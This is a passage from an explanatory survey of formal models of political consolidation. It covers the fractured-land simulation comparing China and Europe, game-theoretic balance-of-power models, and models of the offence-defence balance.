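| Measure of resources | Population density in 0 CE | Potential cereal yields, with a head start for river soils |
| Forests of northern Europe | A barrier to conquest | Not included |
| War across water | Only across narrow channels | Across up to about 330 km |
| China's index | Passes 0.75 after about 250 steps | Passes 0.5 after about 300 steps |

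The new measure of resources is the most important improvement. By 0 CE China had already been united for most of two centuries, so its population may have resulted partly from unification. The draft also gave the median Chinese cell about twice the resources of the median European one. When the researchers doubled Europe's population to remove this advantage, Europe became much more unified, but still less so than China.

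In the published model, the median Chinese cell starts with almost no productivity advantage, and the median European cell ends with a small one. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, working paper, 2020, revised 2022) puts median productivity in 1500 at 0.53 for China and 0.60 for Europe. The main result held despite this change, which makes it more convincing.

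The claim that the model also gets the speed of Chinese unification right is less convincing. In the draft, the researchers dated step 250 to between 200 BCE and 0 CE, close to the first unification under the Qin in 221 BCE. But each step is five years, so 250 steps from their starting point of 1200 to 1000 BCE end between 50 and 250 CE. In the published model, China consolidates even later, and the researchers compare this with the slow absorption of the south, which lasted until the conquest of Yunnan in the thirteenth century. They say in both versions that the model captures the speed of consolidation, although the simulated dates differ by centuries.

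### Where the mountains are

Hoffman was right about the amount of mountainous land, but the simulations suggest that this amount does not explain why the model unites China and leaves Europe divided. With heat and cold included, the median terrain penalty in the 2022 revision is 1.41 for China and 1.37 for Europe. A war between two median cells therefore ends without a conquest about 59% of the time in China and 58% in Europe.

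Without heat and cold, the medians are 0.95 and 0.56, and the corresponding figures are 49% and 36%. Conquest is then harder in a typical part of China than in a typical part of Europe, but China still unites faster.

A small invented map shows how this can happen. It has eleven cells in a row, each producing one unit, and two of them are mountains with a penalty of 2. If both mountains are at one end, the other nine cells form a single plain. Borders on the plain move after every war, and a larger state is more likely to win the next one, so one state will eventually hold all nine cells. It then has a 30% chance of winning a war against a single mountain cell and a 3% chance of losing.

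Moving the mountains to the fourth and eighth positions divides the flat land into three plains of three cells each, and each plain can produce its own state. Once these states have absorbed the mountain cells between them, they are about equally strong and meet on ground where most wars end in stalemate. Each side has only about a one in six chance of gaining land in any war. The row could still unite by chance, but it would take much longer.

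Europe resembles the second map. The Alps and Pyrenees separate Italy and Spain from France, and the sea separates Britain and Scandinavia from the rest. Productive land is also spread out, so several states can grow at the same time. China's highest ground is in the south and west, away from the large, fertile plain around the Yellow River. A state that unites this plain has more resources than any of the smaller regions around the plain.

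The northern European plain is also flat, but it is long, narrow in the west and open to attack from several directions. The Tibetan plateau and the Pacific protect northern China on two sides. The model divides a state's resources among its active fronts, so a state with fewer fronts can use more of its strength on each.

In the baseline runs, every unification of China began in one of three adjoining plains: the northern plain, the middle Yangtze or the Yangtze delta. Similarly, eight of the ten historical dynasties that ruled most or all of China began in the Yellow River basin or the lands to its north, and the other two began in the Yangtze basin.

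### Changing the rules

Turchin's model lost much of its fit when states preferred weak neighbours as opponents, so the way states choose opponents is an obvious thing to test. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tried one rule under which a cell fights the neighbour that offers the highest expected gain, and another under which it is equally likely to fight any neighbour. China united faster under both rules.

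Raising the scale of the terrain penalty from 0 to 8 made both regions less unified, but China stayed ahead at every value. Multiplying the secession rate by ten nearly halted consolidation in Europe, while China still reached a high degree of unification by 1500. At that rate, a state covering all of Europe would lose about 900 of its 1,285 cells every 250 years.

Another possible weakness is that the model normally lets a state use its full strength on any land border, however remote, whereas in Cederman's models power fades with distance. One version in the 2022 revision reduces each cell's contribution according to the ruggedness of the easiest route to the battlefield. China still came out ahead in that version, and also when the data on crops, soils or temperature were replaced.

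The researchers then added rivers, tropical disease, the soft loess soils of northern China, and the steppe. States from the eastern steppe fought as if they had three times their actual resources. None of these additions changed the main result, and a version that combined them behaved much like the baseline.

These tests strongly support the claim that China unites before Europe. They provide less evidence about how divided Europe should be in 1500, because Europe's index falls as the terrain penalty rises, and with no obstacles Europe unites too.

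### Could history have gone differently?

The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui rejects the idea that China was destined for a unified empire. She argues that Europe's fragmentation also depended heavily on contingent events. In the model, chance influences when wars start and who wins them, but the same pattern appears in every baseline run.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also changed the starting point. In one experiment, they began with the map of 250 CE, when Rome still dominated Europe and China had split into three kingdoms, and let states collapse at random. The Roman Empire never returned after it collapsed, while China began to consolidate again after every collapse. In a second experiment, they divided China into seven regions and gave Europe an empire the size of Charlemagne's, and China still ended up more unified than Europe.

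These experiments are evidence against the view that a few lucky battles or an early lead decided the outcome. They don't test whether better policies could have changed it, because the simulated rulers have no policies. Historians' explanations for the Qin conquest include a programme of reforms such as conscription, irrigation and land registration. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that Qin's rivals pursued the same reforms, but the model can't show what would have happened if those rivals had reformed sooner or allied more successfully.

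The baseline also makes China too stable. China was united for 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BCE and 1911, or about 54%. In the baseline, its index rises towards 1 and shows no comparable cycle of collapse and reunification. Such cycles appear when the researchers add random crises that break each state into its individual cells, on average once every 1,000 years. The model can then explain why China reunites, but not why the crises occur.

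The baseline model also produces nothing like the Roman Empire. It still didn't when the researchers made the land around the Mediterranean more productive, or when they instead tripled the military strength of states from the area around Rome. With both changes, the Mediterranean's index reached 0.5 by the end, but the resulting empires rarely matched Rome's borders. The researchers conclude that the Roman Empire depended on an unusual combination of circumstances. That is plausible, but the model could also be missing something that helped Rome succeed.

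Turchin objected to the fractured-land hypothesis for a different reason, arguing that China's early and persistent unification needs explaining, rather than Europe's division. The simulations partly support him because only China unites completely, though a dominant state often emerges in northern India and the Middle East.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues answer that Europe is unusual too, because its states are both fairly large and evenly matched. When they calculated the index for only the five largest states in each region, it stayed near 0.2 in both Europe and Southeast Asia. But the largest states in Southeast Asia usually had fewer than 100 cells, an area slightly smaller than Laos, while Europe's grew much bigger. The index measures relative size, so a few substantial powers can have the same score as a few tiny ones.

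They report that Turchin and the essayist Tanner Greer made arguments similar to Hoffman's about China's mountains. The results on where mountains are located answer that objection, at least within the model.

### Wrong empires in Africa and the Americas

The model does much worse outside Eurasia. In the baseline, several large states form in sub-Saharan Africa, but Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues say that no large agrarian state lasted there before 1500 except in Ethiopia. They suspect that the crop data overstate how productive hot regions were, since diseases limited the use of farm animals and many technologies arrived late.

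They therefore lowered the productivity of very hot and very cold land and prevented African cells from conquering one another until step 150, or about 250 BCE. African states then stayed relatively small, although one larger than France occasionally formed in southern Africa.

In the Americas, the model produced empires in Argentina and the eastern United States instead of Mexico and Peru. According to the crop data, the 50 most productive cells in the world are all in Argentina or the United States. But the model assumed that maize was available throughout the Americas from the start. Maize actually spread slowly, and farmers without iron tools struggled to break up the tough prairie sod.

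The data also left out guano, the seabird droppings that made poor land in Peru highly productive. When the researchers added guano and the gradual spread of maize to the model, large states usually formed in the Andes, on the Pacific coast and in Mesoamerica.

Neither set of corrections changed the results for Eurasia. But the researchers chose them after seeing where the model had failed, so the improved maps do not independently confirm the model. In both regions the errors came from estimates of what the land could produce, and correcting them required information about local farming and disease that was not in the terrain data.

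## What do balance-of-power models that can be solved mathematically show?

China united before Europe in every baseline run of the fractured-land model, but a set of runs can't rule out occasional exceptions. A theorem that nobody can profitably destroy a certain kind of state holds for every distribution of power that meets its conditions, including those nobody would have thought to simulate. A proof can also give the exact point at which a result changes, which a programmer has to search for by trying one setting after another.

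These models have to be simple, because one as elaborate as EARTH is very unlikely to be solvable on paper. Theorists usually start with a handful of states that know everything about one another. They then look for an *equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no state would gain by changing only its own. A proof that a peaceful equilibrium exists shows that peace is possible, but not how often real states would reach it. Pepinsky's objection to simulations also applies here, since a theorem can be correct even if its assumptions are false.

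### More than half of everything

Before the 1980s, political scientists had little success formalizing the balance of power with game theory. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, made progress by assuming that leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) developed the theory in a book, *The Balance of Power*.

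In the basic model, each state holds some amount of a single resource, which stands for both wealth and military strength. The total is fixed and every state knows what the others have. Any coalition with more than half of the total can eliminate everyone else and divide their resources. A coalition with exactly half can defend itself but can't conquer anyone.

The theory distinguishes two kinds of stability. A system has *system stability* if every state can guarantee its own survival, and *resource stability* if every state can also guarantee that it keeps its resources. As Van Belle explains, a system with resource stability is frozen, so no state in it can disappear. A system can have system stability without resource stability, because resources can change hands without any state losing its independence.

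Theorists call a state *essential* if some coalition needs it to win, meaning that the coalition has more than half of all resources with the state and half or less without it. In this model, essential states survive, and they can eliminate the other states at no risk to themselves.

A small state is inessential only if no coalition needs it to win. Suppose four states hold 110, 100, 80 and 10 units, and a coalition needs more than 150 to win. Any two of the three large states can win without the smallest, and no large state can win with only the smallest as a partner. The smallest state is therefore inessential, and it disappears.

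In the dispute from the section on EARTH, by contrast, A had 45 units, B had 25, C had 20 and D had 10. A coalition needs more than 50 to win. A falls short alone but reaches 55 with D, so D is essential even though it also has only 10 units.

### Paying a rival to reach exactly half

An essential state still needs a way to escape when a coalition forms against it. For example, if three states have 120, 100 and 80 units, a coalition needs more than 150 of the 300 units, so any two of the states can destroy the third.

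Suppose the states with 120 and 100 units threaten the one with 80. They must first agree on how to divide its units. If either ended up with more than 150, it could eliminate the other next, so the only safe division gives 30 units to the state with 120 and 50 to the state with 100, which leaves each with 150.

The threatened state can offer the largest state the same 30 units without a war. If the largest state accepts, the three states hold 150, 100 and 50. The largest state then has all it could have expected from the war, and the coalition breaks up.

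Nothing can change after that. The two smaller states together have exactly half, so they can defend themselves but can't defeat the largest. The largest could win only with help from one of them. But if the largest gained even one unit, the state that helped it would be its next target, so neither will help it gain anything.

Any of the three can save itself in this way. The cheapest rival to pay is whichever is already closest to half.

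| State under threat | State it pays | Payment | Holdings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one with 80 | The one with 120 | 30 | 150, 100 and 50 |
| The one with 100 | The one with 120 | 30 | 150, 70 and 80 |
| The one with 120 | The one with 100 | 50 | 70, 150 and 80 |

Both of the strongest state's rivals are further than it is from holding half of all resources, so it has to transfer the most and ends up the weakest of the three.

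A threatened state can't always save itself by transferring resources to a rival. If five states have 20 units each, a threatened state could give its rival everything it had and the rival would still have only 40 of the 50 units it needs. The threatened state would then have to break up the coalition by offering some of its members a better deal against another state.

In this model, states can become less equal in power even if they all stay independent. In the first row of the table, all three states survive, but the effective number of powers falls from about 2.9 to 2.6, a change that a researcher who only counted states would miss.

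### How fragile is the balance?

In the frozen distribution, the largest state needs only one more unit to be able to create a universal empire. If it grows by 1% from 150 units while the other two states don't grow, it will have 151.5 of 301.5 units, which is more than half, and it can eliminate both of them. Misjudging strength is just as dangerous. A state that wrongly believes it has more than half of the units will start a war it can't win, and if its neighbours believe this too, they may give up too early.

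Niou and Ordeshook acknowledge that their model leaves out growth, the cost of war and misperception. The 1989 book adds growth and war costs, along with geography and preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival becomes too strong. Growth makes the timing of resistance important, because once a fast-growing state holds exactly half, the others can only defend themselves. They need to act while they still have more than half between them.

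A state that hands over 30 units also has to trust the recipient to drop its plans. Niou and Ordeshook took up this problem in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), using a model in which no outside authority enforces agreements. They asked when the balance of power, or collective security, would still protect every state.

Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, had already analysed a game without binding agreements, in which states act in a specified sequence. He found that a system with a fixed total of resources can be stable with two, three, four or five states, and that conflict of interest promotes stability. The three-state example suggests why this might be true. When one state's gain is always another's loss, every state has to worry about an ally that is about to hold more than half of the resources.

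Wagner argues, contrary to much of the earlier literature, that three is in a well-defined sense the most stable number of states. The test for essential states supports this. If each of three states has less than half the total resources, any two together have more than half, so all three are essential. A fourth state may not be essential.

### Why one power usually wins in the long run

Since 2013, the economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica have worked on a different family of models, in which wars break out partly at random. They study what share of a very long period a system spends unified rather than divided. The same question arose in the coin-toss world once a single ruler could face a revolt.

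In *Survival of the Weakest*, Levine and Modica (2022) model a world with two societies and two pieces of land. In a *balance of power*, each society holds one piece, and one may attack the other. In a *hegemony*, the model's equivalent of a universal empire, one society occupies both pieces, and the occupied society may revolt.

In each period, one group gets the chance to start a conflict. It weighs the likely gain against a random shock to its willingness to fight, which is nearly always negative enough to prevent war. If war breaks out, both sides choose how much effort to make, and either can win. Hegemonies and balances of power therefore both fall eventually, but they differ in how long they last.

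*Outsiders* are peoples who can interfere with the two societies but are hard to attack in return. Levine and Modica's main example is England, which could intervene on the continent after about 1400 while its navy and short coastline protected it. Outsiders don't make decisions in the model, but they raise the chance that a revolt against a hegemon succeeds and lower the chance that one rival conquers another. Levine and Modica reason that a hegemon threatens outsiders more than two powers occupied with each other do.

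Call the outsiders' strength η (the Greek letter eta). Let A(η) be the basic chance that an attack on a rival succeeds, before either side's effort is taken into account, and R(η) the basic chance that a revolt succeeds. If both societies are run by their military elites, a balance of power is the usual condition when

R(η) > A(η)

and hegemony is the usual condition when the inequality is reversed. In words, a balance lasts if outsiders are strong enough to make a revolt against the hegemon more promising than an attack on an equal. As η grows, R rises and A falls, so there is a single threshold.

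For example, if R = 0.2 + 0.2η and A = 0.6 − 0.2η for η below 2, the two are equal when η = 1. When η = 0.5, an attack has a basic chance of 50% and a revolt 30%, so hegemony is the usual condition. When η = 1.5, both the chances and the result are reversed.

A gap of 20 points doesn't sound decisive, but its effect grows as wars become rarer. Levine and Modica use a parameter σ for this, and a higher σ means that groups are less often willing to fight. Leaving aside some factors that don't depend on σ,

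time in hegemony / time in balance ≈ e^(σ(A − R))

When the gap is 0.2 and σ is 10, the ratio is about 7, so the system spends 88% of its time under a hegemon. Raising σ to 50 raises the ratio to about 22,000. Levine and Modica call a condition *stochastically stable* if it takes up almost all of the time when σ is large.

The tendency towards hegemony comes from Levine and Modica's assumption that, without outsiders, a revolt against a ruler of both territories is less likely to succeed than an attack on an equal. This is reasonable, because the hegemon has more land to draw on, but it already implies most of the conclusion. The proof adds the exact threshold and shows that a modest difference in odds produces an overwhelming difference between the time spent under hegemony and under a balance of power.

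They also claim some historical support, saying that their data contradict the idea that a balance of power is typical and that Wohlforth and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2007 with data from much earlier periods.

### Which societies share the balance?

Levine and Modica also distinguish *extractive* societies, in which military elites take a great deal from commercial elites, from *inclusive* ones, in which they take less. In their model, an extractive society is more likely to beat an inclusive one than to lose to it, but two inclusive societies can balance each other for most of history.

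This requires strong outsiders, low transfers to the military in inclusive societies, and poor fortifications. The commercial elite of an inclusive society pays the same whether or not its country occupies the neighbour, so it gains nothing from an attack and loses nothing if an occupied neighbour breaks free. It therefore makes no effort to stop a revolt, but the occupied commercial elite has a strong incentive to rebel against the high transfers that the occupier imposes.

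An inclusive empire therefore collapses quickly. Good walls would save it, because they protect even a garrison that puts little effort into defence. Cannon made those walls much less useful, and Levine and Modica argue that this allowed inclusive states to survive side by side in Europe. India had strong outsiders but no modern artillery until the British came, so Levine and Modica expect a balance between extractive states there. They argue that in China, Genghis Khan's empire weakened the outsiders and extractive hegemony followed.

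The historical argument is less certain than the theorem. Outsiders in the model never conquer anyone, but Genghis Khan was an outsider and his successors conquered China. England's position also changed with technology, and the Channel did not stop Julius Caesar. A historian therefore has to decide century by century who counts as an outsider, and may be tempted to decide after seeing whether an empire formed.

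Bennett's simulation makes the difficulty worse, because outsiders have the opposite effect in it. Its very large states formed only under pressure from steppe nomads. Ko and colleagues (2018) make a similar argument, attributing China's unity to a threat from one direction, but Levine and Modica reply that India also faced one. An outside threat could plausibly have both effects, but neither model includes both.

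Outsiders can also intervene deliberately. In a model first circulated in August 2016, Levine and Modica (2016) find that peace generally comes after the defeat of the weak if nobody intervenes. Sufficiently strong intervention can produce a "cold peace" in which the weak survive. (Whether humans could play this part among rival AI systems is a question for a later section.)

### Other solved models

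Levine and Modica compare their results with two other recent models. Dziubiński and colleagues (2021) model conflict across a network and find that when the technology of war favours the richer side, wars are incessant and end in hegemony. Bilancini and colleagues (2022) find that a balance can last only if weaker groups are likely to start conflicts. In all three models a balance depends on something that works against the strong, though only Levine and Modica's includes outsiders behind one-way barriers.

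Later bargaining models add time and more states. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) models bargaining among any number of states whose military strength changes partly by chance. Every state knows the others' strength, so war in the model can't result from misjudgement.

Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, gives a reason to doubt that threatened states can always save themselves by making payments. Under a standard result, two states with full information and the ability to keep promises can always find a deal that both prefer to war. Gallop shows that three such states may be unable to find one. His model covers the outbreak of war rather than the elimination of states, but it is relevant to the three-state example because the payments there depend on a deal being available.

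Poulshock's *The Foundations of Political Realism* tries to derive realism from six postulates. In the model, agents send power to one another, either to help or to harm. With his settings, for each unit of help, the giver loses one unit and the receiver gains two. For each unit of harm, the attacker loses one unit and the victim loses three. If two agents start with 10 units each and send each other one unit of help, both end up with 11. If they send each other one unit of harm instead, both end up with 6.

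Each agent's satisfaction is

uᵢ = sᵢᵅ / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where s is an agent's power and α is greater than 2. The sum of squares is closely related to the one in the effective number of powers, so an agent prefers its rivals to be divided. Suppose it has 5 units. It is two-thirds more satisfied facing five rivals with one unit each than facing one rival with five. An agent that cared only about its share of total power couldn't tell these situations apart, because it has half in both.

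Poulshock gives no rule for choosing actions and calls finding one a critical task. Without it, his equations can rank situations but can't predict who survives. He also picked the settings because they seemed to produce the behaviour he wanted. One result does bear on survival, though. An agent that cares little about the future prefers to receive help from everyone and give none, while a more patient agent returns some of that help, because mutual help makes both stronger.

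### Why the two main families disagree

States in Niou and Ordeshook's models are also more patient than the groups in Levine and Modica's. A state considers what its ally will do after the war, while each group cares only about the current period.

In the three-state example, if the states with 120 and 100 units think only about the next war, they eliminate the state with 80 and divide its resources in proportion to their strength, which leaves them with about 164 and 136. Both have gained, but the larger one now has more than half, so it eliminates the other in a second war and becomes a universal empire, even though all three states could have survived indefinitely. The state with 100 units could have prevented its own elimination by refusing any division that gave its partner more than 150.

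However, foresight can't save the smaller of two unequal states if there is no third state, and in that case Niou and Ordeshook's rules also lead to universal empire. Levine and Modica's model has only two societies, so its pessimistic results about the balance of power may be largely due to the lack of a third state that could change sides. The outsiders partly play that role, but they can't make or break alliances.

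The models also differ in how they treat chance. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, a coalition with 151 of the 300 units always wins, so a state is permanently safe if no other state can destroy it without endangering itself. In Levine and Modica's model, any attack has some chance of succeeding. If far-sighted states faced the same uncertainty, they could make their balance last longer but couldn't guarantee that it would survive.

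## Does the balance between attack and defence decide the outcome?

In Levine and Modica's model, a balance of power lasts if a revolt against a ruler is more likely to succeed than an attack on an equal. Most political scientists ask a simpler question: how much easier or harder is it to take territory than to hold it? They call this the *offence-defence balance*. Realists generally expect a defensive advantage to keep a state system stable. The models support this less than one might expect, partly because "offence-defence balance" often refers to three different things.

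### Three quantities under one name

If A and D are the attacker's and defender's strength, a contest function can include an advantage for the defender:

chance that the attacker wins = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + (g × D)ᵐ)

Here g is the *defender's advantage*, the number of attacking units that one defending unit can match. A common military rule of thumb puts it at three. The exponent m is the decisiveness. The remaining quantity, the share of the loser's power that the winner can use, matters only after the war.

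High decisiveness favours whichever side is effectively stronger, though people often treat it as good for attackers. Suppose the defender's strength is multiplied by g = 3. An attacker with twice the defender's strength before multiplying wins 40% of the time when decisiveness, m, is 1, but only 23% when m is 3. If the attacker has six times the defender's strength, its chance of winning rises from 67% to 89% as m goes from 1 to 3.

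The share of conquered power that a state can use determines whether conquest leads to further conquest. A state that absorbs ten others of equal strength and can use all their power is eleven times as strong as its next victim. If it can use only a fifth of their power, it is three times as strong, and with g at 3 it has an even chance of winning its next war. The shift from indirect to direct rule that Cederman and Girardin modelled raises this share without any change in weapons.

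Johnson and colleagues gave the defender no advantage, and most of their runs ended with one state. In Cederman's 2001 model, a single ratio governs both when states attack and when they win, so when he lowered it and 66 states became six, the change could have come from bolder rulers, more effective armies or both.

### When can rivals coexist without a ruler?

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Hirshleifer (1995) modelled participants who can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Each one divides its effort between producing from what it holds and fighting to keep it or take more. He concluded that such an anarchy lasts only if decisiveness (m) is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it can give way to a formless condition he called "amorphy", or to a more organized system such as a hierarchy.

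A simplified rule shows why m matters. Suppose two sides redivide everything they own in each round, in the ratio of their strengths raised to the power m, and fight the next round with what they got:

new ratio = old ratioᵐ

If one side starts 1.2 times as strong as the other and m is 2, the ratio successively becomes 1.44, 2.07, 4.3 and 18.5. If m is 0.5, it becomes 1.10, 1.05, 1.02 and 1.01. A lead grows when m is above 1, stays the same when m is exactly 1, and shrinks when m is below 1.

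Now let each side choose what fraction f of its resources to spend on fighting. If m is below 1, the ratio of their resources settles at

(f₁ / f₂)^(m / (1 − m))

When m is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so a side that devotes a 10% larger share of its resources to fighting than its rival ends up with 10% more resources. When m is 0.9, the exponent is 9, and the same extra effort leaves it with 2.4 times as much as its rival. The rival has to respond, and both sides end up devoting much of their resources to fighting.

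If income is whatever a side doesn't spend on fighting, two equal rivals will each spend m / (2 − m) of their resources on it. That is 33% when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 0.8 and 90% when m is 0.95. If a side needs an income of 40% of its resources to survive, the income condition fails once m passes 0.75, well before it reaches 1. Anarchy then breaks down even though neither side has gained a lead.

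The threshold of 1 doesn't apply to most models of conquest. In the two-state world from the first section, each war moves one of 100 territories. With an exponent of 0.5, which is well within the stable range of the simplified rule, one state still takes everything after about 244 rounds on average. The average is 147 rounds with an exponent of 1, and 2,500 if a fair coin decides each war.

The difference arises because the simplified rule redivides all resources each round, so a side with 55% can drop back towards half in the next. A state that has conquered 55 territories, by contrast, keeps them until it loses a war, and it wins more often than it loses if the exponent is above zero. Lower decisiveness therefore only delays consolidation, unless something else restores the losers.

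*A Life-Cycle Model of Human Social Groups Produces a U-Shaped Distribution* models conquest with fairly low decisiveness, assuming that a group's chance of victory rises in proportion to its size. Large groups came to dominate small ones, mainly by outnumbering them, but groups of very different sizes persisted for hundreds of simulated years. The paper's authors expect that a squared law, which they consider more realistic for modern war, would produce this pattern faster and tilt it further towards the largest groups, but they did not run that version.

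### How a strong defence can help an empire

In Cederman's 1997 experiments, an advantage for the defence and defensive alliances both made hegemonic take-off more likely. Lazer explains that these conditions slow the growth of predator empires, but also block the growth of states that could have become rivals.

This works because a fixed defensive advantage protects a small state from states of similar size much better than from a much larger one. If every defending unit counts triple, a state with one unit can hold off a neighbour that brings two, but not an empire that brings 20. An alliance of four such states could match up to 12 units, which would stop most conquering states early in their growth but not that empire.

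Slower growth can make a single empire more likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten states could each become an empire, and each has the same independent chance of reaching the critical size in time to matter.

| Chance for each state | No empire | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| 1% | 90% | 9% | 0.4% |

When growth is easy, several empires nearly always appear together and can check one another. When growth is moderately difficult, a lone empire is the most common result. A very strong defence prevents empires from forming. If Cederman's mechanism works like this, the effect of strengthening defence should reverse at some point.

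Cederman himself warned against "exaggerated confidence in the robustness of the results". Lazer thinks the finding counts strongly against Waltz's followers but less against realists such as Robert Gilpin, who already saw world politics as a hierarchy in which great powers fight over the rules.

The 2001 model seems to show the opposite, since easier attack led to consolidation there. But its states had already grown to a moderate size when the new military technique arrived, whereas the defensive advantage in the 1997 experiments affected states that were still tiny. A strong defence may therefore harm a system of many powers most when states are small, because it stops rivals from growing, and help it most once rivals have grown, because it protects them. This is only a conjecture, since it compares two versions of the model and the 2001 result comes from a single run.

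States' welfare doesn't rise steadily with the strength of the defence either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter an attack. They do worst at intermediate levels, where deterrence requires heavy spending and any war that breaks out is large. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and less destructive. This result doesn't show when states are more likely to survive, because even a quick war may eliminate one.

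### What happens when both sides invest more?

All the formulas so far in this section depend on the *ratio* of the two sides' strengths, so doubling both armies doesn't change the predicted outcome. Hirshleifer pointed out in an earlier note that this is one of two main families of contest function. In the other, the outcome depends on the *difference* between the two sides' strengths, so 200 units against 100 is a much more lopsided fight than 20 against 10.

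Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that growing investment can change which side has the advantage. In their example, a wall along half a border is much less than half as useful as a wall along all of it, because the attacker can go around. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence could plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

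In one model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several points along a front. The defender doesn't know which, so it spreads its force evenly. The attacker concentrates as many troops as it can at a few points. At each of these, the force that breaks through is the attacking force minus some multiple of the defending force.

Suppose there are ten points, each with room for one division per side, and a defending force can stop an attacking force twice its size. The defender spreads its forces evenly across the points. If each side has one division, the attacker sends all of it to one point, meets a tenth of a division, and gets 0.8 of a division through. If each side has three divisions, 1.2 get through. If each side has five, the defender has half a division at every point, and nothing gets through.

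Their second model concerns *zero days*, software flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. If each side searches at random, the expected number is

zero days = flaws the attacker finds × share of flaws the defender misses

The table applies both models to sides that invest equally, with ten points on the front and ten flaws in the software. A unit of investment is one division or enough searching to find one flaw.

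| Investment by each side | Divisions that break through | Zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Investment at first helps the attacker, who can exploit gaps in the defence, and later helps the defender as those gaps close. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this pattern follows if full coverage makes a point safe, the defender can eventually cover every point, the attacker can find gaps before then, and a breakthrough at one point is enough to do real damage.

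Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition about covering every point. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping its target, on average three missiles out of ten get past ten interceptors, and 30 out of 100 get past 100. A ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in each other's way. Drones can hover and coordinate, so a defensive swarm might form such a wall, though Garfinkel and Dafoe consider that far from certain.

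Garfinkel and Dafoe expect these effects to become more important as AI and robotics make it cheap to deploy more weapons and search more code. Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more investment by both sides, so they should help attackers at first and defenders later, once defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. But automated tools might also lead both sides to the same flaws. If the attacker and defender find the same five of ten flaws, the attacker has no zero days, compared with an average of 2.5 when they search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect ambiguous.

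The model's long-term prediction also depends on the assumption that a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a patch and every user has to install it. If installation takes months, a defender could know about every flaw and still be vulnerable.

Their argument about land war suggests that consolidation could slow as states grow. A square state of 100 cells has 40 border edges, while one of 400 cells has 80. If every cell supports one unit of troops, the smaller state has 2.5 units per border edge and the larger one has 5. As states merge, their forces get denser along the remaining borders, which could eventually make further conquest harder. A contest function that uses only the ratio of strengths leaves out this effect.

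The 2013 model by Turchin and colleagues has the opposite tendency, because high ground adds a fixed amount to the defender's power. In the earlier example, hills cut the attacker's chance of success from 58% to 37%. If both states were ten times as powerful, the same hills would cut it only to 55%. In that model, terrain therefore protects small states but hardly affects wars between large ones.

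### Does the balance matter more than secession, alliances or geography?

Secession can be compared with decisiveness in the two-state world, again with a 1 in 100 chance of a revolt in each round that the map is united. The table shows the share of time the map is united for each size of rebel state.

| Contest function | One territory revolts | Half the map revolts |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 4% |
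| Exponent of 0.5 | 99% | 29% |
| Exponent of 1 | 99% | 40% |

If only one territory revolts, the empire usually takes it back in the next round, even when decisiveness is modest. If half the map breaks away, the two sides start as equals and a long contest follows. The size of the breakaway state makes more difference than doubling the exponent. Counting revolts would not show this, because a united map has the same chance of a revolt in all six cases.

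Alliances can outweigh the balance between attack and defence. In Niou and Ordeshook's basic model, conquest is about as decisive and profitable as it could be, but three far-sighted states can still all survive.

Decisiveness also affects which alliances form. In the simplified version of EARTH, rational states had a reason to join a war with low losses if the exponent was 2, but not if it was 1. A researcher who varied the exponent but held alliances fixed would therefore miss part of its effect.

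In the fractured-land model, the general difficulty of conquest only partly decided the outcome. It affected how far consolidation went in both China and Europe, but the location of geographic obstacles determined where it went furthest.

Only *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* comes close to ranking the parameters directly, and the exponent is one of its two most influential. This is good evidence that decisiveness matters among warring villages, where rebellion was always possible. It can't establish a general order of importance, because each parameter's apparent influence depends on the range over which the researchers varied it.

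### Can anyone measure the balance without knowing who won?

Historians who infer that defence had the advantage from the small number of conquests can't then use that advantage to explain why there were so few. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) asks whether there is a meaningful balance between attack and defence that substantially affects how likely and severe wars are.

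In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann respond to complaints that the concept has no agreed definition and that nobody can measure it. They define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. An analyst could in principle estimate this before a war, which avoids the circularity of inferring the balance from the war's outcome.

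The balance between attack and defence is difficult to measure in practice. Many historians think the European powers failed to foresee the attrition of the First World War because they had not recognized how much machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that there is no single balance to measure, since it depends on the attacker's objective, the kind of conflict and the states involved. By their argument it also depends on how much the defender has spent, so an estimate made for small armies may be wrong for large ones.

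It is hard to separate the defender's advantage (g) from decisiveness (m) using records of past wars. Suppose attackers with twice the defender's strength win two-thirds of their wars. This would be expected if g and m were both 1, but also if g were 1.41 and m were 2. Attackers would win 50% of evenly matched wars in the first case and 33% in the second. But states seldom attack without expecting to be stronger, so the evenly matched wars that would help distinguish the two cases are rare.

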